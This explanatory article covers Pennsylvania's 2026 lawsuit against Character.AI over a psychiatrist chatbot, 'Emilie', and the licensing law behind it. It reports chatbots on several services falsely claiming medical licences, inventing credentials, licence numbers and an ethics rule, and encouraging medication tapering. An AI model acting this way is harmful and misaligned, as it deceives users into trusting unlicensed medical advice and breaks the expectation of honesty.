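# Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI over chatbots that pose as licensed doctors

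## The lawsuit, the platform and the licensing law

On May 1, 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State and its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. Its users chat with characters, personas whose lines a computer program writes, and some of these characters present themselves as doctors. The state alleges that a psychiatrist character called "Emilie" told a state investigator that it held a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. The state wants a court to order the company to stop. The company filed for bankruptcy in October, and as of December 6, a hearing on the sale of its platform was set for the next day.

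### Who sued, and for what

The case is No. 220 MD 2026 in the Commonwealth Court, where Pennsylvania's government files many of its own civil suits. The Pennsylvania Department of State opened it with the *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), or "the petition". "In equity" means that the state is asking for an order about the company's conduct, not for money. The petition has 38 numbered paragraphs and a single count, under the Medical Practice Act, the Pennsylvania statute that governs who may practise medicine. Its only request is that the court order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The Department does not name anyone who was harmed, and the Act does not require it to.

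Pennsylvania sued only the company, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Redwood City, California. The petition does not identify whoever wrote the Emilie character. The state argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to talk with the public while presenting itself as a licensed doctor.

Governor Josh Shapiro made the suit public on Tuesday, May 5, four days after the filing, though some coverage treats the two dates as the same. The Shapiro Administration's announcement said the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would bind the company during the case, but the petition asks only for a final order. The announcement also refers to several characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, while the petition details one conversation with one character. The company declined to comment on the suit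 that day. It pointed to its disclaimers, which tell users that characters are not real people and that they should not rely on them for professional advice, as Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*.

### What was new about it

The administration called the suit the "first enforcement action of its kind announced by a Governor" and the first to come out of the Department of State's investigation of companion bots. Neither claim covers suits by other officials, and Kentucky had already sued the same company in January over harm to minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the suit as the first that Pennsylvania has brought against a bot's owner over medical content. *Character flaw*, by the law firm McDermott, makes the broadest claim, calling the suit the first enforcement action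 anywhere to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without authority. That may well be true, but the governor's office did not claim it, and it is harder to check because a licensing board can write to a company without telling the public.

A coalition of advocacy groups used the same legal idea before Pennsylvania did. In June 2025 it sent a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C. The coalition accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar service, of enabling therapy chatbots to practise without a licence. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which had led the coalition, welcomed Pennsylvania's suit and hoped it would be the first of many.

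The way Pennsylvania divides enforcement helps explain why this case is about licensing and not deceptive marketing. According to the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI*, the Department of State, which answers to the governor, handles professional licences and unlicensed practice, while the attorney general enforces the consumer protection law. Pennsylvanians elect their attorney general separately. A governor who wanted to bring a case through his own departments could therefore readily use the licensing law.

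### How Character.AI works

Character.AI runs on a large language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train such a model on a huge collection of books, articles, code and social media posts, adjusting it until its predictions fit the patterns in that material. When a user types a message, the model generates a likely continuation, a piece at a time. This basic procedure does not check whether the result is true.

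The service is distinctive because users can make their own characters by supplying a name, a description and perhaps some sample text. The Department writes in its petition that characters can be "trained" to have a personality, but this is a loose use of the word, because making a character does not build a new model. The same underlying model generates the replies of a pirate and a physician, using different text for each. If that text casts the character as a psychiatrist, the model becomes more likely to produce what a psychiatrist would say, including answers to questions about where the psychiatrist trained and is licensed.

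Kindroid, another chatbot company, told Spotlight PA (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, in June that its model cannot look anything up in the Pennsylvania medical board's registry. If a user asks a physician character for a licence number, the model makes up a plausible one that fits the role, much as it might make up a legal citation or a patient's history, according to the longer version of the statement in AM 920 The Answer's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*. Kindroid was describing its own product, and Character.AI's could differ in its details. Still, one would expect any model that predicts text and has no access to the registry to invent a number, even if no programmer intended to deceive anyone.

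The Department's lawyers say the service has over 20 million monthly active users worldwide, citing the company's engineering blog, and over 18 million characters, citing a website that compiles statistics. Neither figure is specific to Pennsylvania. The lawyers give no count of the characters that pose as clinicians. They state only that such characters exist and that a search for "psychiatry" brought up a large number. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general in the bankruptcy case have since cited more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. That is a count of accounts, so it does not conflict with the figure for monthly active users. In the fall of 2025 the company barred minors from open-ended chats.

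The basic service is free. A subscription called Character.AI+ costs $9.99 a month and mostly makes the service faster, with priority access, shorter delays and no waiting rooms. The investigator used a free account, so the state does not allege that anyone paid for a consultation with Emilie.

### Why states license doctors

States check doctors before they start practising because most patients cannot judge a doctor's competence and may discover that a doctor is incompetent only when it is too late. In *Dent v. West Virginia*, decided in January 1889, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an 1882 state law that required doctors to have a certificate from the State Board of Health. A doctor could qualify with, for example, a degree from a reputable medical college or ten years of continuous practice in the state. The Court reasoned that few people can assess a physician's learning, so they have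 to rely on the licence.

Every state now has a statute of this kind, usually called a medical practice act, and a board to enforce it. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes the practice of medicine as a privilege, rather than an inherent right, that the people of a state grant through their elected representatives. *The Role of State Medical Boards* (Carlson and Thompson, 2005) explains that applicants for a licence must show their medical education, work history and personal character, and pass a three-step national examination that covers, in order, basic science, supervised patient care and unsupervised practice. Doctors must then renew their registration periodically, and most states require proof of continuing education. The board can investigate complaints, hold hearings, put doctors on probation, and suspend or revoke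 their licences.

A licence shows that someone once passed an exam, and also that a public body has a file on them and can act if things go wrong. The licence number links the person giving the advice to that file. A patient who doesn't look up the number will be just as reassured by a made-up one, which links to no file.

In Pennsylvania this work falls to the State Board of Medicine (the Board), part of the Department of State, which licenses professionals. The Board oversees physicians, physician assistants, nurse-midwives, acupuncturists, athletic trainers and several other occupations. Its authority also covers unlicensed practice of those professions, according to the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*. Emilie's supposed specialty, psychiatry, falls under the Board because American states issue a general licence to practise medicine. A psychiatrist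 in Pennsylvania therefore needs the same kind of licence as a surgeon.

Character Technologies has no medical licence for the Board to suspend or revoke, so the Board's usual sanctions are of little use. The Act also allows the Board to ask a court to stop unlicensed practice, and the Board has done so here. Deciding whether the claim to a licence was true is unlikely to be the hard part of the case, because no AI chatbot is licensed for any health care profession in the state, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's complaints page, *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*.

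### A statute from 1985

The Medical Practice Act, which governs who may practise medicine, dates from December 20, 1985. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 143* (2022) changed its provisions on prosthetists and related occupations. Pennsylvania had no law specifically about chatbots when the Board sued. At least five other states did, according to White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*. The title of the law firm Duane Morris' commentary on the suit, *No AI Law, No Problem*, refers to Pennsylvania's lack of such a law.

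Governor Shapiro told legislators in February that the field of companion bots "is entirely unregulated" (*Governor Shapiro’s 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery*). A few sentences later, he called bots that claim to have a Pennsylvania medical licence "dangerous — and I would argue, illegal". Both statements can be right if no rules were written for chatbots but the general licensing law covers them anyway. The Board now has to persuade the court that the licensing law does cover them.

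In the same speech, Shapiro asked for four new rules. Companies would have to verify users' ages and get parental consent, direct children to the authorities if they mention self-harm or violence, and periodically remind users that they are not talking to a human. The rules would also bar bots from producing sexually explicit or violent content that features children. None of the four deals directly with a false claim to hold a medical licence. The reminders come closest, but a user could know that Emilie is software and still believe that someone had approved it to give medical advice. Lawmakers had not adopted the proposals when the Board sued.

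The Department relied on the older statute, so it could go to court within three months of the speech without waiting for the legislature. But the Board must now show that language legislators wrote with human practitioners in mind also covers a software company. The Act covers people who claim to be authorised to practise medicine as well as those who treat patients. This helps the Board, because its evidence about the licence is much clearer than its evidence of any treatment.

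### Timeline, February to December 2026

The bankruptcy dates below come mainly from two notices on the company's blog, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The information on other states' filings comes from the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) and Jones's commentary *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

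- **February 3:** Shapiro tells the General Assembly that he has ordered state agencies to explore legal action against the developers of companion bots.
- **Later in February:** The Department of State sets up a 12-member AI task force and a process for complaints about chatbots.
- **March:** Shapiro and Attorney General Dave Sunday hold a roundtable on AI; the task force has about 10 cases under review, by the Shapiro Administration's count.
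- **May 1:** The Department and the Board file the petition in Commonwealth Court.
- **May 5:** Shapiro announces the suit.
- **June:** Spotlight PA reports that other companies' chatbots still pose as doctors.
- **October 12:** Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware (No. 26-11603).
- **October 14:** A coalition of 40 attorneys general asks for protections for children and consumers in any sale.
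- **November 4:** The bankruptcy court approves the rules for bidding on the company's assets.
- **November 20:** State attorneys general question the planned sale in a further filing.
- **December 1:** Scheduled date of the auction.
- **December 2:** The company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million.
- **December 7 and 8:** Scheduled court hearing on the sale, originally set for December 3 and 4.
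- **About December 31:** The company expects to complete the sale, if the court approves it.

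## The conversation with "Emilie"

The state's evidence of a false licence comes from one conversation between the character "Emilie" and a professional conduct investigator from the Pennsylvania Department of State's Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation. Paragraphs 17 to 29 of the Department's petition describe the conversation, quoting a few of the character's replies and paraphrasing the rest. The petition attaches no transcript and doesn't give the date of the conversation.

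It is unclear why he was looking at Character.AI. A Department spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint was "confidential", which implies that somebody had complained. Governor Shapiro has said he challenged the Department to try the technology and see what risks it posed, which could also be true.

### What the investigator asked and what came back

The investigator was in Harrisburg, the state capital, when he opened an account on the company's website with his Commonwealth email address. His location ties the conversation to Pennsylvania, where the Board alleges the unlawful practice took place. He then used the site's prompts to create a character through which he could talk with other characters. The petition doesn't describe this character, an omission that matters because the service tailors its messages to the persona a user adopts, according to *A Large-Scale Analysis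 of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026). What the investigator wrote about himself could therefore have affected the replies.

The investigator searched for "psychiatry" and picked Emilie from the results. The character's description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He had not yet typed anything to Emilie, so he could not have prompted the claim that she was a doctor.

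He told the character that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication could help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." The petition does not allege that the assessment took place, or that the character recommended a particular drug or treatment.

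Emilie also claimed to have gone to medical school at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years, and to be fully registered as a specialist in psychiatry with the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom. The investigator asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania, his home state. "I actually am licensed in PA," it answered, adding that it "did a stint in Philadelphia for a while". It gave its licence number as PS306189, which, according to the petition, is not a valid number for practising medicine and surgery in the state.

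### The licence number

Anyone can look up a Pennsylvania licence in a state database called PALS, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *About Professional and Occupational Licensing*. In this case, the PS at the start of the licence number is already a clue. InforMed's *Pennsylvania Physician First Renewal Ebook*, a continuing-education guide for doctors, says that licence numbers start with MD for doctors of medicine and OS for doctors of osteopathic medicine, followed by five or six digits. The guide lists no physician format that starts with PS.

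Based on one example, PS appears to be the prefix for psychologists. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Disciplinary Actions* (2025), which lists the sanctions that the state's licensing boards announced that June, includes a doctor of medicine with the number MD428872 and a psychologist with the number PS009293L. Psychologists have their own board in Pennsylvania, so even a genuine PS number would not allow its holder to practise medicine.

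The petition says that PS306189 is not a valid medical licence, but it does not mention the prefix or say whether the number belongs to somebody in another profession. The number probably belongs to nobody. Pennsylvania has about 6,641 actively licensed psychologists, according to a filing with the state's Independent Regulatory Review Commission, and the psychologist on the June list has a number below 10,000, so 306189 looks far out of range. This is a guess, because the state may not issue numbers in a simple sequence, but a search of PALS could confirm or refute it.

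The psychologist's prefix on the licence number makes it even clearer that the licence was false, but it might also give the company a minor argument. The petition alleges that the character claimed a licence "issued from the Board" by giving a false number, but the State Board of Medicine would not issue a psychologist's number. That argument seems unlikely to help the company much, because Emilie had claimed to be a psychiatrist with a Pennsylvania licence, and few patients would know which letters to expect.

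### Why a model playing a doctor invents credentials

The language model continues a text that includes what Emilie's creator wrote and the conversation so far. According to Lee and Joseph, a creator can fill in a short description, a greeting that opens the conversation, a long description of up to 500 characters, and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters for anything else. Between July 2024 and January 2025, they collected data on about three million Character.AI characters, of which only 33% had a long description and 4% had a definition.

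The petition quotes Emilie's short description but doesn't specify what the other fields contained, if anything. If they were blank or unspecific, the model made up Emilie's whole career, including her studies at Imperial College and her work in Philadelphia, from a job title and the investigator's side of the conversation.

To answer honestly, the chatbot would have had to drop the role. A chatbot playing a psychiatrist is unlikely to write "I am a computer program and did not train anywhere" unless the company has taught the model to step out of character at such moments.

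Each reply then becomes part of the text that the next reply has to fit. The stint in Philadelphia explains why Emilie would have a Pennsylvania licence despite the British career she had already claimed. The model presumably made up the licence number too, and "PS" may come from the first letters of "psychiatry", but nobody outside the company can tell from the petition.

The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), the advocacy groups' June complaint, describes a test on Character.AI. The testers created a "Trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. One of them then told the character how glad they were to see that it was a licensed therapist, and asked for its licence numbers and the states where it was licensed. The character claimed a licence in North Carolina and, when the tester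 asked again, gave the number 5255. The job title and the tester's assumption that it was licensed seem to have influenced the character more than its written description did.

The same testers also asked the site's most popular mental health character, "Therapist", for the number of the counselling licence it had claimed. It refused, saying that its code of ethics forbade counsellors to identify themselves publicly. Both the rule and the licence were made up. The refusal fits the same explanation, since discretion is also plausible in a counsellor, but it means that one cannot predict from the role alone whether a character will give a number.

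The role a chatbot is given appears to matter a great deal. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) tried a character on the companion service Replika. It declined to give medical advice until he told it that it was a doctor, and then it gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances, so developers can apparently limit invented credentials.

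### How much one chat can show

The state's evidence for the exchange itself looks solid. William C. King, a professional conduct investigator, signed a statement that the petition's facts are true to the best of his knowledge, subject to the penalties for making false statements to the authorities. (The petition does not say whether King held the conversation himself, though his job title matches.) Character Technologies presumably has its own record of the chat and could easily expose a misquotation. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) reports the company's public response that user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. That response concerns how users should take Emilie's words and leaves open whether the model produced them.

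A full transcript would still help. The petition's quotation about the Pennsylvania licence begins mid-sentence with "and yes…", so the character had probably written something before it. The missing words might not matter, or they might make it more obvious that both sides were playing parts.

The investigator also steered the conversation by bringing up medication and asking about Pennsylvania, so the petition doesn't show that Emilie would have claimed a Pennsylvania licence to a user who never asked. This would matter if the Board had to prove that Emilie advertised the licence to everyone, because one answer to one direct question would not be enough. But "are you licensed here?" is an ordinary question for a patient to ask a doctor, and a false answer does the most damage then because the patient is probably deciding whether to rely on the advice.

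A single chat also can't show how often this happens, since a model can answer the same question differently on another day. At least one reporter has tried to repeat it. Shapiro told CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) that a reporter at WNEP, a television station in the Scranton area, had read the petition, followed basically the same prompts on the same app and "got the same result". The only difference he recalled was that the chatbot claimed to be a medical professional from New York. According to WNEP's headline, reproduced in the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, the bot also gave the station an actual doctor's licence number. This would be worse for a user than Emilie's number, because anyone who looked it up would find a real physician's record. Shapiro didn't say which character the reporter had used,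 so the test is better evidence about the platform than about Emilie.

### What 45,500 interactions means

Users had interacted with Emilie approximately 45,500 times as of April 17, 2026, according to the petition. That is about 120 times the median of 373 for characters in Lee and Joseph's data, though the comparison is rough because their data is more than a year older and their sample started from creators featured on the homepage. The "Therapist" character already had 46 million interactions in June 2025, about a thousand times Emilie's count.

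The figure is hard to convert into a number of people. The petition doesn't define an interaction. The Decoder's *Teens are reaching out to AI therapy bots at Character.ai* treats the site's public counts as messages and notes that the company does not disclose how many users each bot has. Lee and Joseph describe the count they collected as a number of chats. If the figure counts messages and a typical conversation ran to 20 of them, 45,500 interactions would be fewer than 2,300 conversations, some of them with returning users.

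The petition also doesn't break the count down by state or give the number of users who asked about a licence, received a false answer or believed it. Axios' *Shapiro sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026) reported that Emilie "told users" it was licensed to see patients in Pennsylvania, but the petition shows only one user receiving that answer, the state's investigator.

### The governor's account

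On May 5, the day he announced the suit, Shapiro described the conversation on CNN in stronger terms than the petition does. He spoke of "investigators", but the petition mentions only one. He said that the chatbot was dispensing medical advice "within just a few minutes", while the petition doesn't give the length of the chat. He also stressed that the investigators used their official email addresses and "were not masking who they were". The petition confirms that the investigator signed up with his official email address, but he then presented himself to Emilie as a patient with symptoms of depression.

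The larger differences concern the advice. Shapiro called the chatbot's information "really dangerous". In the petition, Emilie raises the possibility of depression, offers an assessment and claims it could assess whether medication would help. A court might count some of this as medical advice. But the petition identifies no instruction that would have hurt someone who followed it, and the only statement it calls false is the licence number. It alleges nothing about Emilie like the behaviour described in the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), where two characters in tests eventually supported a user in tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personalised plans for doing so.

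The written announcement is closer to the evidence. In it, the Shapiro Administration said that "in one instance" a chatbot had falsely claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, presumably referring to Emilie.

Shapiro also told CNN that the company was "preying on our children". The petition makes no allegation about children, and the one user it describes is a state employee. When the host, Jake Tapper, suggested that Shapiro had no evidence of harm and was acting as a precaution, Shapiro said this was incorrect and pointed to complaints his task force had received from parents and others. Neither he nor the petition described anyone whom a character had injured.

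## How Pennsylvania looks for chatbots that pose as professionals

The task force that Shapiro mentioned on CNN consists of 12 Department of State employees who look into chatbots posing as licensed professionals. It grew out of his budget address of February 3, 2026, in which he told legislators that "we've even discovered bots" claiming to have Pennsylvania medical licences. Someone in his administration had therefore apparently started testing chatbots before the task force existed. Shapiro ordered the departments of State and Health, the State Police and his Office of General Counsel to explore legal options against developers, and he announced the task force later that month.

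### The task force and its complaint form

At first, the task force's job was to determine whether companion bots were practising a profession without a licence under existing law, and what the state should do about it. By May, the Shapiro Administration had added the question of whether licensed professionals were using such bots inappropriately. It did not give an example of inappropriate use. The state has far more power over licensees. If a counsellor let clients believe that a chatbot's messages came from her, her board could suspend her licence without having to decide whether a software company can practise a profession.

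The department did not answer when White asked who the 12 members were and how it had chosen them, so it is unclear whether any of them knows how language models work. That knowledge would help them tell a rare slip from a fault that a company could easily fix.

Anyone can report a chatbot through an online form, a hotline or an email address. On its complaints page, the Pennsylvania Department of State asks for reports of "any negative experience" with a chatbot that provides unlicensed health care. People can also report something they think is happening to someone else. The department promises that "trained experts" will review every complaint. The page is almost entirely about health care, although the task force covers unlicensed professional practice in general. According to the Shapiro Administration, the department shares information about complaints with the attorney general's office,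 and the two refer cases to the responsible authority.

Few people have used the system. In March the state had received nearly a dozen complaints and had about 10 cases under review, according to the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday on Protecting Pennsylvanians*. By May the number of complaints had risen to 18, which appears to be the latest public count. Neither count includes a breakdown by company, so it is unclear how many of the complaints are about Character.AI.

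The low count is weak evidence of how often chatbots falsely claim to be licensed, because a user who believes that a chatbot is a doctor has no reason to complain. Altoona Mirror's *State targets AI misinformation* (2026) describes a study in which 300 people read answers to medical questions, some by medical professionals and some by chatbots. The participants found inaccurate chatbot answers trustworthy and were inclined to follow them. Such users are unlikely to call a hotline, so the department will probably find more cases by searching for them than by waiting for complaints.

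The March figures came out at a roundtable that Shapiro held in West Chester with Attorney General Dave Sunday. False doctors seem to have been a minor topic there. Parents from Radnor High School spoke about AI deepfakes of their daughters, a subject the administration returned to in a video, *Pennsylvania Families Impacted by Predatory AI Speak Out*. A psychiatrist from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia worried that parents have no idea how much time their children spend with chatbots. Sunday said that the duties of different officials often overlap. The state's campaign is much broader than the licensing law, and most of its public events have been about children, although its first lawsuit is based on a chat with an adult.

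### From a search to a court filing

The suit against Character Technologies is the only case where the public can follow the department's method from start to finish. The department tells people to file a complaint if they want it to investigate a possible violation, so a complaint would normally come first, but it is unclear whether this case began with one.

An investigator from the department's Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation then opened an account and talked to "Emilie" as a patient. His questions fit the statute well. He asked whether the character could carry out an assessment, which bears on practising medicine, and whether it had a Pennsylvania licence, which bears on holding out, or presenting oneself as authorised to practise.

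The department then checked the licence number, which was unusually easy because it also keeps the state's licensing records. It can establish that a licence is invalid without an expert witness. It has so far avoided the much harder question of whether a chatbot's medical advice was any good.

According to the petition, the Pennsylvania Department of State recorded the number of Emilie's interactions on April 17 and last checked its online sources about the company and its technology on April 30. The investigator, William C. King, signed his statement on May 1, and the petition reached the court at 3:16 that afternoon. The department's chief counsel and two of its prosecuting attorneys signed the petition.

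The petition does not mention the task force. The administration says the suit follows the task force's investigation, but King's statement gives only his post in the Bureau, and the members' names are secret. The task force may have run the investigation itself or only decided what to do with the Bureau's findings.

Whoever ran the investigation needed only a free account, a conversation with the chatbot and the state's own licensing records. A journalist could do nearly all of this, since the public can also look up licences.

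### Spotlight PA's test of ten services

In June, a month after the suit, White described such a test for Spotlight PA. He found ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots through online articles and message boards. He picked a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, entered a description to create one. He then presented hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five services gave him a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when he asked for one.

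| Service | Where the doctor character came from | What the company told Spotlight PA |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | The reporter chose an existing character, "Dr. Jenna" | No response |
| Janitor | Not specified | No response |
| Kindroid | Not specified | Its terms of service say that it offers entertainment and no medical advice |
| Replika | The reporter created it | It "is not a medical triage service" |
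| Nomi.AI | The reporter created it | No response |

Dr. Jenna is the closest match to Emilie. Talkie listed more than 37,000 "connectors" for the character, presumably people who had chatted with it, and more than 1,300 followers. The chatbot suggested that White's symptoms could come from depression and asked about his family history. When he asked for its credentials, it claimed five years of practice and gave the licence number 12345. A Pennsylvania physician's licence number starts with letters, so someone who knows the format would find this one even less plausible than Emilie's.

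Some of the chatbots said they needed more information and asked further questions instead of offering a diagnosis right away. A careful doctor would do the same, which may make the character more convincing.

White does not name the other five services or describe their answers. He writes that only "a handful" of role-playing sites claimed to be licensed, which implies that the rest did not. But it is unclear whether the rest refused to play a doctor, which is quite different from playing one and offering a diagnosis without inventing a licence number. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none of which claimed a licence, were among the ten. If they were, the sample had only seven companion and role-playing services, and five of those seven gave a false number.

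The two companies that replied said their products were not meant for medical advice. Replika also told White that the suit against Character.AI had raised "valid concerns" and that the company had "taken measures" to address them, but it did not say what these were. Its character still produced a false number in his test. The measures may have come later, or they may not have covered a user who tells the chatbot that it is a doctor, as White had done. Kindroid would not comment on possible legal action against it.

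Neither the Department of State nor a spokesperson for Shapiro said whether Pennsylvania would look into the five services. The department declined to discuss possible investigations or lawsuits and encouraged people to report chatbots to its hotline. The spokesperson said that the state would keep "holding bad actors accountable" and talked mainly about children.

### What a reporter's test can show

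White's results are good evidence that chatbots on services other than Character.AI also give false licence numbers. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them, because White looked for doctor chatbots, or created them, and then asked for their licence numbers. He also chose popular services instead of drawing a random sample. Even with a random sample, five out of ten would be compatible with a true share of roughly 20% to 80% of such services.

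The test did not measure the quality of the advice either. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that in a study she co-authored, doctors judged about 76% of the diagnoses from common language models accurate. She said the error rate was more than double that of an average physician. This suggests that a false licence could lead people to trust advice that is wrong fairly often, but the study tested common language models, not characters like Dr. Jenna.

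Who made the character also matters. Replika and Nomi.AI require users to create their own characters, so White had himself set up the doctors whose licences he asked about and could hardly have been deceived about what they were. On Talkie and Character.AI, a user can come across a doctor that a stranger wrote, and may know nothing about it beyond a name and a short description. Of the five chats, the one with Dr. Jenna would probably be the easiest for the Board to take to court.

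### Why sue only Character.AI?

One reason Shapiro gave on CNN, according to the Shapiro Administration, is that the company has 20 million users who trust its product. Its size matters more because users share their characters, so one persona can reach thousands of people. A single order against the company could therefore affect many supposed doctors at once. The same effort would achieve less against a service where each user creates a private companion.

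Suing one company first also makes sense because the law is untested. If the court decides that the Medical Practice Act does not cover a chatbot company, the state loses one case instead of six. If the Board wins, it can cite the decision in letters to the other companies, and some might change their products without being sued. Replika's statement is a small sign that the suit affected a competitor before any ruling.

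The objection is that the same conduct continues on other services. An order against Character Technologies would not bind Talkie, and a user who could no longer find Emilie could be talking to Dr. Jenna within minutes. If false licences endanger patients, they do so on smaller services too. Character.AI could also lose users to competitors that still offer what it had to remove.

This objection is unlikely to help the company much in court. Agencies can't pursue everyone, and American courts generally let them choose their targets unless the defendant can show an improper motive, such as retaliation for its speech. The objection is stronger as a criticism of policy, because the state has cheaper tools than a lawsuit and can use them against many companies at once.

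In December 2025, Pennsylvania Attorney General Sunday and 41 other attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots and warned that some of the harms might violate state laws, as Downard reported. Sunday, one of four attorneys general who led the effort, listed 13 recipients and said the coalition wanted safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The recipients named in the Iowa Attorney General's copy of the letter (2025) include Character Technologies, Replika and Nomi AI, but not Talkie, Janitor or Kindroid. The Department of State could send a similar letter about false licences to all five services in White's test, with the Medical Practice Act attached. The department does not comment on investigations, so it may already have done this privately.

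On balance, the objection is a weak reason not to have sued Character.AI, but it does support following up. In May it was reasonable to begin with the largest target, and officials hinted at further action. Seven months later, this still appears to be the only suit to come from the task force's work. The state's test of the law also depends on a case against one company, which filed for bankruptcy in October, according to the Chapter 11 notice on its blog. If the case ends without a ruling, the Board will have no precedent to use against the other services and will have to start again with one of them.

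## Practising medicine and claiming to be licensed

The Board's case depends mainly on holding out, which means claiming to be authorised to practise medicine, because it is debatable whether a court would call anything Emilie did practising medicine. This is a problem for the Board because the section of the Act that allows it to go to court mentions practising medicine and offering to practise it, but not holding out.

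### What the Act forbids

Section 422.10 of the Act, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, reserves four kinds of conduct for medical doctors. The petition quotes all four but doesn't sort its evidence among them. This is one way to do it:

| Conduct reserved for medical doctors | Where the petition alleges it | Closest evidence from the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Practising medicine and surgery | Paragraphs 31 and 33, in general terms | Emilie mentioned depression after the investigator described his symptoms |
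| Purporting to practise | Not argued separately | Emilie offered an assessment and called it "within my remit as a Doctor" |
| Holding forth as authorised to practise, by using a title | Paragraph 35 | The description "Doctor of psychiatry" |
| Holding forth as authorised in any other way | Paragraphs 16, 34 and 36 | The claim to be licensed in Pennsylvania and the false number |

Purporting to practise medicine means claiming to treat patients, while holding forth as authorised means claiming to have permission to treat them. The two are easy to confuse. A retired surgeon who tells her neighbours that her lapsed licence is still valid is holding forth as authorised, even though she doesn't claim to treat anyone. The Pennsylvania Department of State alleges in paragraph 34 that the character "purports to hold a license", which describes a breach of the ban on holding forth with the verb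 from the ban on purporting to practise.

The Act's definitions, also on FindLaw, are very broad. "Medicine and surgery" means the art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man", with or without drugs. The only exception is for healing by prayer or other spiritual means. "Healing arts" covers diagnosis and treatment "in any manner whatsoever" of any ailment of the human body. Neither definition requires a fee. Taken literally, they could cover a personal trainer or a newspaper column about sleep, so courts have to limit how far they reach.

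The Board is suing under Section 422.38, which makes it unlawful for any person to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a valid licence.

### Why practising is hard to prove

The petition offers little evidence that Emilie actually practised medicine, since it doesn't allege that the assessment Emilie offered took place. The Board could argue that linking the investigator's symptoms to depression was itself a diagnosis. The company could answer that Emilie only suggested looking into that possibility.

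Pennsylvania courts have usually had much more evidence that a defendant was practising medicine. In *Commonwealth v. Allison* (1944), the court upheld the third conviction of a man whose limited licence let him treat people with herbs and massage at a physician's request. Allison said he could cure appendicitis in an hour without surgery. He also admitted on the witness stand that he took patients without a referral, examined them, diagnosed their ailments and prescribed treatments, so there was no question that he was practising medicine.

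A more recent case, under the current Act, shows how much evidence the Board may need when the defendant denies that the conduct was medical practice. Robert Grafton, a surgeon with a Michigan licence, received $5,000 for each trip to Pennsylvania to attend breast operations performed by another doctor, Michael Gleeson. A news crew filmed Grafton handling an instrument inside a patient. The Board disciplined Gleeson for helping an unlicensed person to practise, and he argued that Grafton was only a consultant. The Commonwealth Court sided with the Board in *Michael F. Gleeson, M.D. v. State Board of Medicine* (2006). Judge Cohn Jubelirer, who wrote the opinion, relied on an expert witness's explanation of why the video showed Grafton practising. She wrote that consulting takes place between two doctors and does not extend to treating the patient.

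Grafton's Michigan licence did not help, because the Act defines a medical doctor as someone with a licence from the Board. By the same reasoning, Emilie's British registration, even if it had been real, would not have authorised the chatbot to practise in Pennsylvania.

In Gleeson's case, the Board had already decided the facts itself, and the judges deferred to its members' medical expertise. In the suit against Character Technologies, the Board is a party asking the court to decide the facts for the first time, so it may need its own expert to persuade the judges that Emilie's remarks about depression amounted to practising psychiatry.

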